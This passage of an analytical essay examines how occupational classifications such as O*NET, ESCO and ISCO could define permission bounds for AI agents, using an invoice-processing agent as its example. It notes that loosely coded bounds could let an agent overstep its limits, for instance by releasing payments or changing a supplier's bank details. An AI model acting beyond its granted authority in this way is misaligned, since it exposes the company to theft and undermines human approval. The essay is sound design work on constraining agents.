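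Knowledge entries fail differently because they don't specify an action. If a bound contains "air transport law", it might mean that the agent may read the law, answer a pilot's question about it or advise an airline on a dispute. These actions carry very different risks, and the label gives no reason to prefer one reading. "Office software" similarly identifies tools without limiting what the agent does with them.

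Entries that describe a person's character are the least suitable for stating what an agent may do. The 2019 report gives "meet commitments" as an example of an attitude, and notes that attitudes describe people more than they describe jobs. Permission to meet commitments doesn't limit what an agent may do. Attitudes are still worth testing for, since a company would want to know whether an agent finishes what it starts, but the result belongs with the evidence about the agent rather than in its permissions.

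Skills may be better suited to recording that evidence than to stating permissions. In the World Economic Forum's profile for agents, one section states what an agent may do and another holds the test results that justify giving it more authority. A company could record in the second section that an agent had passed a test of a particular ESCO skill, and state the permitted work in the first. This would keep the ordinary meaning of "skill" and avoid implying that an agent may do whatever it is able to do.

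An author who still wants to use ESCO for permissions could start by leaving out the entries it marks as knowledge or transversal skills. That would remove most of the labels that cannot work as permissions. Someone would still have to read each remaining label, because the marks do not separate an action such as "serve beverages" from a standard such as finishing within budget.

*The UK Standard Skills Classification* (2025) describes skills as what people need to perform specific job tasks competently, and it lists the tasks separately. One edition links 3,350 occupational skills to 22,583 tasks and 5,056 knowledge concepts. A bound could therefore cite a task, and the test evidence could cite the linked skill. ESCO has no separate list of tasks, so the bound and the evidence would have to cite the same label.

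### Translating between O*NET and ESCO

A crosswalk is a published table linking the codes of one classification to those of another. The European Commission and the US Department of Labor made one between ESCO and O*NET, mainly to help with job matching, training and labour statistics. A company might hope to use it to convert a bound written in O*NET terms into one written in ESCO terms.

The European Commission's account of the method describes work in three batches between mid-2021 and mid-2022. A language model first turned the titles and descriptions of occupations into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that similar meanings would produce vectors pointing in similar directions. For an O*NET occupation with vector u and an ESCO occupation with vector v, the similarity score was

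cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A score near 1 means the model represents the descriptions as close in meaning.

For every O*NET occupation, the model listed the ten ESCO occupations with the highest scores. A member of the ESCO team then used the descriptions, tasks and job titles to decide how the occupations in each pair were related. A second person checked the decision, and a third joined if the two disagreed. The Department of Labor reviewed the results, and the two teams discussed any remaining differences.

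The best of the three models ranked the right ESCO occupation first for 85% of the exact matches, and for 90% when the team also counted looser matches. These figures measure how good the suggestions were before people checked them, so they don't show the error rate of the finished table.

The main table contains four kinds of match. In an exact match, the two occupations have the same scope. In a broad or narrow match, one occupation covers more than the other. A close match links occupations that are similar but differ in scope. The Commission also publishes a longer version that includes "related" matches. These went through neither the quality checks nor the American review, so they should not be used as the basis for a permission.

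On current counts, no more than about a third of ESCO's 3,039 occupations can exactly match one of O*NET's 1,016, because two distinct ESCO occupations cannot both have the same scope as one O*NET occupation.

The other matches change what a bound permits. A match to a wider occupation makes the bound permit too much, a match to a narrower one makes it permit too little, and a close match can do both. These errors can also build up, because a bound that widens in translation from O*NET to ESCO may widen again in translation back.

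A few rows are coarser still, pointing only to a three-digit ISCO minor group. R-bloggers' *The boring part first* (2026) describes a practitioner's attempt to use the table as a bridge from O*NET to the Australian and New Zealand classification. The practitioner dropped these rows because they were too broad to place. One of the groups, 213, contains biologists, farming advisers and environmental protection professionals, so a permission written for one of these occupations could cover all three after translation.

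The largest loss occurs because the official table covers only occupations. Suppose a company in Ohio lets an agent match order forms with invoices, which O*NET lists as a task for bookkeeping clerks. The table has no row for this task, so the company can use it only to find a corresponding European occupation. The company must then read through that occupation's essential and optional skills and choose a similar one itself, which is the most important step.

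Hunter and Plaimauer matched O*NET's intermediate work activities to ESCO's skill groups, which provides a more direct route through the skills hierarchy. The activity above the invoice task is "Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data", and their draft had a group for analysing and evaluating information and data. This group preserves the kind of work but omits the orders and invoices. They also warned that many of O*NET's activities were too mixed to assume a one-to-one match.

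Even perfectly matched terms would not make the authority the same in each country. According to a second evaluation on alphagov, British and American job roles may differ because of technology, business practice, legislation and regulation. For regulated professions, ESCO directs users to a database of each member state's rules. A bound that covers several countries would need a similar reference to local law, which neither a skill label nor a crosswalk can supply.

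A cautious company could keep both the original American term and its European translation, and let the agent do only work that falls under both. Work covered only by the European term would stay forbidden, but so would some work that the American term covers. Someone who understood both terms would still have to decide whether a particular piece of work fell under each.

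## What would a bound written in occupational codes allow and forbid?

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, posts an entry to the ledger and prepares the payment. It may not release payments or change a supplier's bank details. Without the second prohibition, the first might not prevent theft. An employee who releases a payment usually sees a familiar supplier and the expected amount, and could send the money to a thief without noticing that the agent had changed the bank details.

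### How to read a coded bound

The author of a coded bound lists some codes as permitted and others as excluded. For any code c, let W(c) be all the work linked to c or to a code below it. If the permitted codes are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the excluded codes are x₁, x₂ and so on, the agent may do the work in the set

(W(p₁) ∪ W(p₂) ∪ …) \ (W(x₁) ∪ W(x₂) ∪ …).

A program collects everything at or below the permitted codes, then removes everything at or below the excluded ones. Work that appears on neither list is forbidden, as in the restrictive mode that ASAM recommends for driving conditions.

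Exclusions matter when an excluded code sits below a permitted one, or when a piece of work has both a permitted code and an excluded one. Otherwise, the author can leave the code off the permitted list.

### One bound in five vocabularies

The table shows one reasonable way to write the company's bound in each vocabulary. The codes come from O*NET's lists of intermediate work activities (IWAs) and detailed work activities (DWAs). For task statements and the ESCO skill, the table gives the wording instead of the identifier.

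| Vocabulary | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| ISCO unit group | 4311 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | None |
| O*NET IWAs | Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data (4.A.2.a.2.a); Maintain sales or financial records (4.A.3.b.6.j); Reconcile financial data (4.A.2.a.2.d) | Execute financial transactions (4.A.4.c.1.c); Authorize business activities or transactions (4.A.2.b.1.c) |
| O*NET DWAs | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data (4.A.2.a.2.a.9); Maintain financial or account records (4.A.3.b.6.j.3); Prepare cash for deposit or disbursement (4.A.2.a.2.d.3) | Execute sales or other financial transactions (4.A.4.c.1.c.4); Authorize financial actions (4.A.2.b.1.c.2); Approve expenditures (4.A.2.b.1.c.4) |
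| O*NET task statements | Three duties of bookkeeping clerks (43-3031.00): "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information"; "Debit, credit, and total accounts on computer spreadsheets and databases, using specialized accounting software"; "Calculate and prepare checks for utilities, taxes, and other payments" | A duty of procurement clerks: "Approve and pay bills" |
| ESCO skill | handle financial transactions | None |

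Each version makes errors in both directions.

| Vocabulary | Wrongly let in | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| ISCO unit group | Issuing invoices to customers; compiling financial reports | Preparing payments, which is not among the group's typical tasks |
| O*NET IWAs | Checking medical images; verifying customers' credit; keeping sales records; perhaps changing bank details | Preparing payments, if this counts as part of executing them |
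| O*NET DWAs | Checking loan applications; sending deposits to a bank; perhaps changing bank details | Preparing payments, if this counts as part of executing them |
| O*NET task statements | Preparing tax payments; perhaps copying new bank details from an invoice | Preparing electronic transfers, because the statement mentions only cheques |
| ESCO skill | Making company payments; exchanging currency; taking card payments | Matching invoices to orders; posting ledger entries |

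A bound written in ISCO codes can't specifically exclude releasing a payment or changing bank details, because these are actions and ISCO only has codes for groups of jobs. Excluding other unit groups would be redundant, since a bound that permits only 4311 already forbids them.

The IWA version covers work well outside finance. "Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data" has 11 DWAs below it, including "Check quality of diagnostic images". The IWA for preparing payments is also hard to find, because O*NET puts "Prepare cash for deposit or disbursement" under "Reconcile financial data". Many authors would choose "Execute financial transactions" instead, which would let the agent release the money.

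Moving down to DWAs removes the medical images but still doesn't clearly separate preparing a payment from making one. Singulariki's *Execute sales or other financial transactions* lists the 36 task statements under that DWA in O*NET 30.3. They include executing wire transfers, which the company wants to forbid, but also "Prepare and mail checks" and "Prepare and process payroll information". The bookkeeping clerk's statement about calculating and preparing cheques is not on the list, so the excluded activity covers cheque preparation by a secretary but not by a bookkeeping clerk.

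Paying out money is also spread over several DWAs. "Issue money, credit, or vouchers", "Pay charges, fees, or taxes" and "Disburse funds from clients accounts to creditors" are separate from the one the author excluded. The author could exclude them all through their parent, 4.A.4.c.1.c, which has 13 DWAs below it. This would also exclude taking customers' orders and operating cash registers, but the invoice agent needs neither. An author's mistakes will generally be safer if the author permits narrow codes and excludes broad ones.

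No choice of level solves the problem of bank details, because changing a supplier's bank details and posting to the ledger are the same kind of work done to different records. The agent needs "Maintain financial or account records" to post to the ledger, but that code could easily cover bank details too. Excluding it would stop the agent from posting entries. Excluding "Update computer database information" (4.A.3.b.1.f.5) would do the same, because a ledger entry in accounting software is also a database update.

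Task statements come closest to what the company wants, although their wording causes new problems. If an invoice includes a notice that the supplier has changed banks, an agent told to "record the necessary information" might copy the new details into the supplier's file. Some statements also combine work that the company wants to separate. Singulariki's *Collect, count, and disburse money, do basic bookkeeping, and complete banking transactions* covers a single duty of office clerks, Task 825, so the company cannot use it to permit bookkeeping without also permitting disbursements. Another statement on O*NET OnLine, "Process invoices for payment", could mean either preparing a draft or completing the transfer.

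Someone writing a bound for payment work might search ESCO and choose "handle financial transactions". Its description, which Nestorbot's *handle financial transactions* reproduces, covers currency exchange, deposits, company payments, guest accounts and card payments. The skill is essential for 36 occupations, including energy traders, bank tellers and people who run bed and breakfasts. The writer could add the missing skills for checking invoices and keeping ledgers, but adding skills would not remove the permission for company payments.

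### How far one code reaches

O*NET release 30.3 has 23,850 links between task statements and DWAs. Dividing them among the 2,087 DWAs and the 332 IWAs gives the average reach of one code:

- 23,850 / 2,087 ≈ 11.4 task statements per DWA
- 23,850 / 332 ≈ 71.8 links per IWA

The second figure counts links, and one statement may link to two DWAs under the same IWA, so the number of distinct statements per IWA is somewhat lower. An author who permits three average IWAs, as in the example, still accepts about 215 links after reading three short labels.

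DWAs vary widely around these averages. According to Singulariki's *What work is made of*, "Advise students on academic or career matters" has 124 task statements, "Evaluate student work" has 115 and "Record operational or production data" has 111. The 24 largest DWAs, about 1% of the total, have at least 54 statements each and account for about 7% of the links.

The codes in the invoice example are also wider than average. The verification DWA has 30 statements and the one for executing transactions has 36, about three times the average. Some record-keeping codes are narrower. According to Singulariki's pages on the two activities, "Record sales or transactions data" has 9 statements and "Maintain records of sales or other business transactions" has 15. An author might consider either for ledger entries, but both are closer to recording sales than to recording what the company owes.

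A high count does not always mean varied work. The 124 statements about advising students come from 52 occupations, probably because O*NET has a separate occupation for each kind of university teacher, and most of these teachers advise students similarly. The 30 verification statements are more diverse, ranging from checking hotel guests' credit to verifying deposits from armoured cars. An author who wants to know what a code covers has to read its statements, which is feasible for 30 statements but tedious for all those under an IWA.

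The range of occupations is even wider at the IWA level. Singulariki lists 86 occupations that evaluate the quality or accuracy of data, including crane operators, umpires and crematory operators. It lists 74 under *Execute financial transactions*, including cashiers, pharmacy technicians and gambling dealers.

This breadth helps people explore careers. A bank teller looking for a new career, for example, benefits from an activity that also appears in a hotel or an insurance office. *O\*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) lists usefulness for career exploration and other human resources work as one of the main aims of the project that updated the DWAs. Someone writing a deployment bound has to add exclusions because the activities are so broad.

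### When work has several codes

The formula above admits work if any of its codes is permitted and none is excluded. A stricter rule would admit work only if all its codes are permitted. Write C(t) for the codes of a piece of work t, P for the permitted codes together with everything below them, and X for the excluded codes together with everything below them. Both rules refuse work that has a code in X. Otherwise they differ as follows:

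- The "any" rule admits t if C(t) and P have at least one code in common.
- The "all" rule admits t if C(t) has at least one code and every code in C(t) is in P.

The "all" rule has to require at least one code. Otherwise, a program would admit work with no codes, because there is no code to fail the test.

Two bank teller duties appear under both the verification DWA and the one for executing transactions: cashing cheques, and preparing and verifying cashier's cheques. Suppose an author permits only the verification DWA and excludes nothing. Under the "any" rule, the agent may pay out money because the work includes verification, but under the "all" rule it may not, because the author has not permitted executing transactions.

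If the author also excludes the second DWA, both rules forbid the two statements. The rules can then give different results only for work that has both a permitted code and a code the author neither permitted nor excluded. The next table applies both rules to the DWA version of the company's bound. The first three rows show plausible codings of the agent's work, and the last uses O*NET's own links.

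| Work | Codes | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | 4.A.2.a.2.a.9 Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data | Admit | Admit |
| Search the database for an order, then match the invoice to it | 4.A.2.a.2.a.9; 4.A.1.a.1.d.7, for searching files, databases or reference materials | Admit | Refuse |
| Check an invoice and send the supplier copies of internal documents | 4.A.2.a.2.a.9; 4.A.4.c.1.e.3 Send information, materials or documentation | Admit | Refuse |
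| Verify a cheque and pay out the money | 4.A.2.a.2.a.9; 4.A.4.c.1.c.4 Execute sales or other financial transactions | Refuse | Refuse |

The company would want the agent to search for the order but not to send internal documents to a supplier. Neither rule produces both results. Under the "all" rule, the author can fix the second row by permitting the search activity, but this also permits any work coded only as searching, which might include looking through personnel files. Under the "any" rule, the author can fix the third row by excluding the sending of information, but this requires anticipating that danger and every other activity the agent might combine with checking an invoice.

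The "all" rule is the better default for a bound that blocks actions. When it errs, it typically stops useful work, and somebody will probably notice and ask for another code. The "any" rule typically errs by allowing an action that nobody considered, which may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

The choice between the two rules affects a minority of O*NET's own statements, because most have only one DWA and the rules always give the same result for work with one code. A company might give its agent's work more codes, particularly if it codes a whole workflow as one piece of work.

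Neither rule can make up for a missing code. Singulariki lists the file clerk's broad financial duty, which includes collecting cash, under the verification DWA but not under the one for executing transactions, so excluding the transaction DWA does not exclude the duty. The "all" rule might still exclude it because of another code, but if verification is its only code, both rules admit it. People who disagree about which codes apply will also disagree about what the bound permits. Under the "all" rule, anyone who wants the agent to do more has a reason to leave off a code that would block a task.

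### Conditions that the codes leave out

Whoever writes the company's bound has to settle several matters for which these classifications have no codes.

| Condition | What it means for the invoice agent | Does it decide the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Whether a payment is for $50 or $5 million | No, because the agent may not release a payment of any size |
| Whose data | Whether a change affects the company's ledger or a supplier's bank details | Yes |
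| Draft or final action | Whether the agent leaves a payment waiting or sends it | Yes |
| Approval | Whether an employee has to release the payment | Yes |
| Reversibility | Whether somebody can undo a mistake | No, although it helps explain the two prohibitions |

If the company later let the agent release payments below, say, $500, the amount would determine whether a payment was allowed. Payments of $499 and $501 have the same codes under all five versions, so the author would have to state the limit separately.

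O*NET has codes that describe approval as a task somebody does, such as "Approve expenditures". A bound that excludes this code can stop the agent from approving its own payments. It does not require an employee to approve them, or stop software from sending a payment that nobody has approved.

A bookkeeper can usually correct a wrong ledger entry, while money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. That is a good reason to treat the two actions differently, but whoever writes the bound can forbid sending money without mentioning reversibility. A company with hundreds of agents might prefer a general rule against irreversible actions, and it would then need to label every action as reversible or not.

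The World Economic Forum's playbook for agents has better terms for these conditions. Its definition of authority includes "decisional authority to make binding commitments", which an agent has only if the company explicitly grants it. This gives the company the distinction it needs between preparing a payment and releasing it, because only the release commits the company. The playbook also has authors state classes of data, which could separate the ledger from the supplier file.

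The company could add three conditions to its coded bound:

- The agent may write to the ledger and to a queue of draft payments.
- The agent may read the supplier file but not write to it.
- An employee who is authorised to make payments releases each one.

Engineers can enforce all three through the accounting system's permissions. Together they prevent both forbidden actions, even if someone assigns the wrong occupational code to the agent's work or the company deletes every code from the bound. The codes are more useful for comparing one agent's work with another's.

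### Finding what two agents have in common

Suppose the invoice agent calls a purchasing agent for help with an order. Under the Forum's rule, the purchasing agent may then do only what both agents may do. If their bounds use the same coded vocabulary, a program can work this out. With A for the invoice agent and B for the purchasing agent, the codes that remain are

(P(A) ∩ P(B)) \ (X(A) ∪ X(B)).

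The program keeps the codes that both bounds permit and removes any that either excludes. The invoice agent has the three permitted DWAs from the first table. The purchasing agent's bound permits two IWAs, "Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data" (4.A.2.a.2.a) and "Purchase goods or services" (4.A.4.c.3.e), and excludes nothing. The calculation has three steps:

1. The program expands the purchasing agent's IWAs into their 19 DWAs, 11 for evaluating data and 8 for purchasing.
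2. It compares these with the invoice agent's three DWAs and finds one match, 4.A.2.a.2.a.9, "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data".
3. It checks this code against the exclusions in both bounds, and none applies.

While working for the invoice agent, the purchasing agent may therefore verify financial data but not buy anything. Two free-text bounds would not allow this calculation.

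The codes show that the two bounds overlap, because 4.A.2.a.2.a.9 begins with the code of its IWA. A program should compare the parts between the full stops rather than individual characters, because 4.A.3.a.2.aa ("Fabricate devices or components") begins with the same characters as 4.A.3.a.2.a ("Build structures") but is a separate IWA at the same level.

The choice between "any" and "all" matters here too. If one agent may only verify financial data and another may only execute transactions, they have no permitted code in common, so a program that compares codes will leave them nothing to do together. But cashing a cheque has both codes, so under the "any" rule each agent could do it alone, and a program that compares the permitted work would let the pair pay out money. Under the "all" rule the two methods always agree, because the pair may do work only if all its codes appear in both bounds.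 Companies whose agents call each other therefore have another reason to prefer the "all" rule.

A program can combine the extra conditions similarly if authors write them in a fixed form. If one agent may prepare payments up to $500 and the other up to $2,000, their shared limit is $500. If one may only read the supplier file and the other may also change it, their shared permission is only to read it.

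## How much digital work do the classifications name?

Bookkeeping is a long-established occupation with many listed duties, so most of the invoice agent's tasks had a code that at least roughly fit. Companies also want agents to do newer work, such as keeping data moving between systems or removing abusive posts, and people use agents at home for tasks that aren't part of any occupation. A classification can fail to name an activity in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

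| Gap | Example | What it does to a bound | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | Writing prompts for a language model, if no term covers it | A restrictive bound forbids the work, because no code permits it | Add a term |
| An entry that is too broad | "Working with Computers" for restarting a failed server | The bound also permits a great deal of unrelated work | Split the term |
| An activity outside any occupation | Planning a family's holiday | The author borrows a code from a job whose circumstances don't apply | Use terms that don't depend on jobs |

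### Placing agents' tasks in O*NET

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) tried to match the tasks that developers use to test agents with categories in O*NET. They collected 43 benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a method of scoring the results) containing 72,342 tasks. Many of the tasks were nearly alike, so the team sampled the larger benchmarks five tasks at a time until new batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks to match.

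Wang and colleagues built two trees from O*NET's data. The domain tree divides 23 job families into occupations and then tasks, with 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve using a computer. The skill tree sorts O*NET's work activities into 4 categories, then 9, then 41. They define a skill as a sequence of actions toward a goal, rather than as an ability in ESCO's sense.

GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, received each task's instructions and a list of the paths through the trees, then picked every path that applied.

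| Result | Domain tree | Skill tree |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| No path | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Invalid path | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Agreement with human checkers | 90.9% | 89.3% |

The last row comes from a check on 90 randomly chosen examples, in which two people sorted the model's answers into fully correct, fully wrong, incomplete, and partly superfluous. With a sample of 90, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. An appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. In that account, the checkers graded answers the model had already given, which probably produces more agreement than choosing codes unaided. Most of the remaining disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing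 because it requires programming.

The skill tree covered 4.3 percentage points more of the tasks than the domain tree, so at least 4.3% of tasks matched an activity but no occupation. Some of these may be errands that aren't part of any job. Others may be work that O*NET's occupations leave out, or tasks with unclear instructions. The rates alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

The choice of benchmarks also favoured high placement rates. Wang and colleagues included a benchmark only if at least some of its tasks corresponded to real work, and agent benchmarks concentrate heavily on programming. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these families account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. The placement rates are therefore good evidence about programming but weak evidence about how well a law firm could classify its agents'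 work.

### Why a high placement rate does not show precise terms

A classification with a single category called "work" would place every task, and everyone would agree on the placement. Splitting a category can't raise the placement rate, because any task that fits a narrow category also fits the broader one above it. The 95.5% is therefore the most that the same model could achieve on the same tasks with O*NET's narrower activities, and the actual figure might be much lower.

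The finest level of the skill tree has 41 nodes, the same number as O*NET's general work activities (GWAs), and the labels Wang and colleagues quote from it are GWAs. On average, each GWA in release 31.0 has 51 detailed work activities (DWAs) below it and about 587 links to task statements. The benchmark tasks cluster in a few of these nodes, especially "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". For an agent that acts only through software, permission for "Working with Computers" rules out almost nothing.

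Only 27.0% of tasks needed just one of these broad activities, while 32.6% needed four or more. To permit even one of the latter tasks under the "all" rule, which admits work only if the author has permitted every one of its codes, a bound would have to permit at least four of the 41 activities. Four activities cover about 200 DWAs on average.

Wang and colleagues also report that the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skill tree and 56.5% of the domain tree. These percentages match 35 of the 41 activities and 13 of the 23 job families, so the team apparently counted a whole family as covered if any task fell in it. Coverage here means how much of O*NET the benchmarks reach, which is different from the share of agents' work that O*NET can name.

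### Counting the computer tasks

Another approach is to count how many of O*NET's statements describe work that someone could do on a computer. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, needed such a list for a survey of what workers want agents to do. They started with 18,796 statements from O*NET 29.2 and kept those that met four conditions:

- The occupation mainly involves using computers, according to the language model GPT-4o.
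- Somebody could finish the task on a computer, again according to GPT-4o.
- O*NET has marked the task as core or supplemental.
- Workers do the task more than monthly.

The filter kept 2,131 statements in 287 occupations, or 11% of the total. Much of what it removed may still be digital. The first condition drops all of an occupation's tasks at once, and GPT-4o applied it after seeing only the occupation's title. If GPT-4o answered "no" for nurses, the filter removed every nursing task, including any that a nurse completes entirely in a records system. The fourth condition removes tasks done once a year, such as preparing annual accounts, although a company might worry more about that task than about any weekly one.

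The condition about core and supplemental tasks excludes unrated statements because they have no type. These statements are among the most likely places to find new digital work.

Such exclusions make sense for a survey, since workers can give useful answers only about tasks they know. Shao and colleagues gathered ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers. But the 2,131 statements are closer to a minimum list of the work a company might give an agent than a complete one.

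Other counts are larger. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* is an online summary of a project that groups such tasks into 18 activities. The project kept 8,372 of the 12,464 statements it screened.

| Count | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 2,131 | Frequent, rated computer tasks in computer-based occupations |
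| Mertens and colleagues | More than 3,000 | Text-based tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,806 | Task descriptions that involve computer use |
| *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* | 8,372 | Knowledge work |

The largest count is almost four times the smallest, mainly because the projects asked different questions. O*NET clearly names thousands of digital tasks. But these counts all start from O*NET's own statements, so they can't be used to find work that O*NET omits, which can only be found by starting from the work itself.

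### A task list for AI research

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho did this for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They wanted to track how much of that research AI systems can do themselves, and concluded that O\*NET's tasks were "way too broad and high-level" for the purpose.

The O*NET occupation nearest to AI engineer is computer and information research scientists, which has 15 tasks. One is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Denain, Kwon and Ho ask what kinds of problems and solutions this covers, and what counts as involving software when almost everything an AI engineer does involves it. Permission to do this task would let an agent fix a typing error in a script or redesign the company's servers.

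Their alternative has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry about the proposal, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has subcategories. Run, for example, has separate ones for monitoring training and test runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service stable for users. Each task has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

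The group "4.1 Monitoring runs" is far narrower than O*NET's statement, but it still includes watching a run, catching problems and getting the run working properly again. An author who wanted an agent to report problems but leave repairs to staff would have to select individual tasks from the group.

Under Epoch AI's rule, Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Someone writing deployment bounds would need to split it wherever a company might allow one part and forbid another. The two rules will sometimes give different results. For example, software may become equally good at drafting and releasing a payment in the same month, but a company might allow it only to draft one.

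Describing every occupation in this much detail would take a lot of work. Sixty tasks for each of O*NET's 1,016 occupations would make about 61,000 statements, more than three times the present number, and workers would have to rate them all. Epoch AI avoided that work by compiling its list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and it invites researchers to correct the list.

O*NET's task statements are also vaguer for some occupations than for others. Denain, Kwon and Ho write that the charge of vagueness applies to "pretty much every other task", but some statements in Shao and colleagues' survey are clear. According to one, web developers keep local copies of a site's files so that they can restore it at once after a failure, which is specific enough for someone to check against an agent's records. The statement that network administrators "Perform routine network startup and shutdown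 procedures" is nearly as clear.

### Supervising agents, writing prompts, maintaining pipelines and moderating content

Hugging Face's *Old Maps, New Terrain* (2025), a post on the AI company's community blog, criticizes ISCO and ESCO as well as O*NET. It argues that their designers worked before most jobs became digital and assumed human limits on attention, dexterity and thought. The classifications have terms for preparing documents but none for "synthetic content creation", such as generating a whole advertising campaign. They also rarely anticipate limits specific to machines, such as which kinds of input a system can handle, or how easily it can do many tasks in parallel.

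The point about synthetic content is only partly right for bounds. O*NET lists writing articles among editors' duties and creating "designs, concepts, and sample layouts" among graphic designers'. These statements name the product, so a company can use them to permit it however it is made. They don't distinguish an original drawing from an imitation of a real actor's voice or face, which a company might well want to forbid. Parallel work is a better example of what the classifications leave out. One duty of compliance officers is to write letters about licensing decisions, and the statement is the same for ten letters or ten million. But a limit on volume, like a limit on the size of payments, belongs among a bound's conditions, so adding tasks to the list would not supply it.

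The post also claims that no current classification can describe workflows that blend human judgement, prompting and oversight. O*NET's emerging tasks are a reasonable place to look for such work, and the table lists the closest matches in release 30.2. A data pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, converts it and delivers it to another system.

| Work | Nearest emerging task | Occupation |
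|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI agents | "Direct the use of drones and autonomous vehicles" for deliveries and inventory | Transportation, storage and distribution managers |
| Writing prompts | "Write code to perform desired actions." | Computer systems analysts |
| Maintaining data pipelines | "Construct and manage economic datasets." | Economists |
| Moderating content | None in the management, business, computing or media families | None |

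None of these matches is close. The managers supervise machines that move goods, whereas software agents may be sending e-mails or changing records. The computing and mathematical family has only two emerging tasks, and the second belongs to actuaries. By contrast, O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* reports that release 29.3 included emerging drone tasks for 55 occupations, so the Center can add tasks for a technology across many occupations once it looks for them. O*NET's release notes show that release 31.0 updated the emerging tasks of 49 occupations, so an author should check the current file before relying on any row of this table.

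O*NET's established statements come closer to naming pipeline work. Online merchants "Create or maintain database of customer accounts", and database administrators write the descriptions that determine how a database stores its contents. An author could probably permit pipeline work by combining several such duties, but they are too broad. Permission to maintain a customer database covers deleting records as well as delivering them.

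Prompts are harder to classify. *Prompt Engineer* (2025), a study of the AI job market, treats writing them as a new job and compares the skills it requires with those of five related jobs. But people in many other occupations also write prompts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that counts of AI workers mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other roles. This distinction also matters for permissions. An agent that writes a prompt to produce a picture uses a tool, while one that rewrites the standing instructions of a shop's customer-service bot changes what another AI system does. O*NET's sentence about writing code might cover both or neither, depending on whether the reader counts a prompt as code.

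According to OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia of workplace safety, content moderation became a large outsourced industry in the 2010s, with thousands of people in Colombia reviewing posts for TikTok. The nearest ESCO occupation, *online community manager*, is broader. World Of Taxonomy's entry describes people in this job as those who "provide and maintain an interactive environment" on social media, forums and wikis. Nestorbot's entry links the job to "online moderation techniques", a label that names methods without specifying what an agent may do with them.

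*User content moderation*, the European Commission's guidance to its own staff for its websites, is more precise than the ESCO occupation. It makes the moderator responsible for regularly auditing public pages, removing unsuitable content as soon as it appears, and arranging cover for absences. A company that wanted to let an agent search for unsuitable posts but leave their removal to a person could state that limit in the words of the guidance, but not with the ESCO occupation.

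ESCO has grown, but much of the growth is of little use for permissions. Version 1.1 added 109 concepts related to digital technologies, according to slides from the European network EARLALL (2022). Version 1.2 added 42 skills and 196 knowledge concepts across all subjects, the European Commission reports. The knowledge concepts, 82% of those additions, don't name actions that a bound could allow. De Santo's doctoral thesis, *Novel approaches of Taxonomy enrichment via distributional semantics* (2025), finds that both ESCO and O*NET struggle to keep pace with the new skills that digitalisation creates.

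### Errands and hobbies

O*NET, ESCO and ISCO describe what people do for a living, so tasks people do for themselves are outside their scope. Placement rates can hide this gap, because a personal task can still be matched to an occupation. Wang and colleagues' sample includes 300 tasks each from TravelPlanner and WebShop, benchmarks in which agents plan trips and shop online. Tasks from each benchmark were assigned to two job families. A person's holiday plans can therefore be classified under an occupation, presumably because other people plan holidays professionally. The same problem arises in studies that code people's chatbot conversations to O*NET.

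This matters more for O*NET's task statements than for the broader activities above them. Each task statement is written for a particular occupation. For example, one duty of ticket agents is to contact "customers or travel agents" about changed bookings, which doesn't fit a person's own assistant because it has no customers. The broader activities are less tied to jobs, so "Purchase goods or services" describes ordering groceries for a household about as well as ordering steel for a factory.

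A company that wants to stop employees from using its agent for private errands has the opposite problem. Booking a flight to a sales meeting and booking one for a vacation fall under the same activity code, so excluding that code would block both. The company has to add a condition about whom the work is for.

### When old terms absorb new work

Broad wording lets old terms cover work their authors did not foresee. "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data" applies to a paper ledger, a spreadsheet and an image of an invoice. Wang and colleagues found that many O*NET activities are "modality-agnostic", applying to both digital and physical work, which helps explain why so few tasks failed to fit the skill tree. A list that named each new tool would need constant additions and would soon contain many obsolete entries.

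This reply is strong when the classifications are used to tell staff what an agent is for or to compare agents across companies. A supervisor counting the banks that let agents verify financial data does not need a separate code for each file format. The reply also weakens the claim that the classifications are simply out of date, since much digital work is familiar work done with new tools.

The same flexibility is a risk in a bound that blocks actions. A company that in 2023 permitted an agent to "Write code to perform desired actions" probably meant scripts. If its staff now count prompts as code, the permission also lets the agent write instructions for other agents, even though neither the company nor O*NET has changed the wording.

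## What happens to a bound when the classification changes?

A bound can also change meaning when the publisher edits the classification behind it. After a company has approved a list of codes, the publisher may remove an entry, rewrite it, or connect it to something else. O*NET, ESCO and ISCO change at very different speeds.

### How often each classification changes

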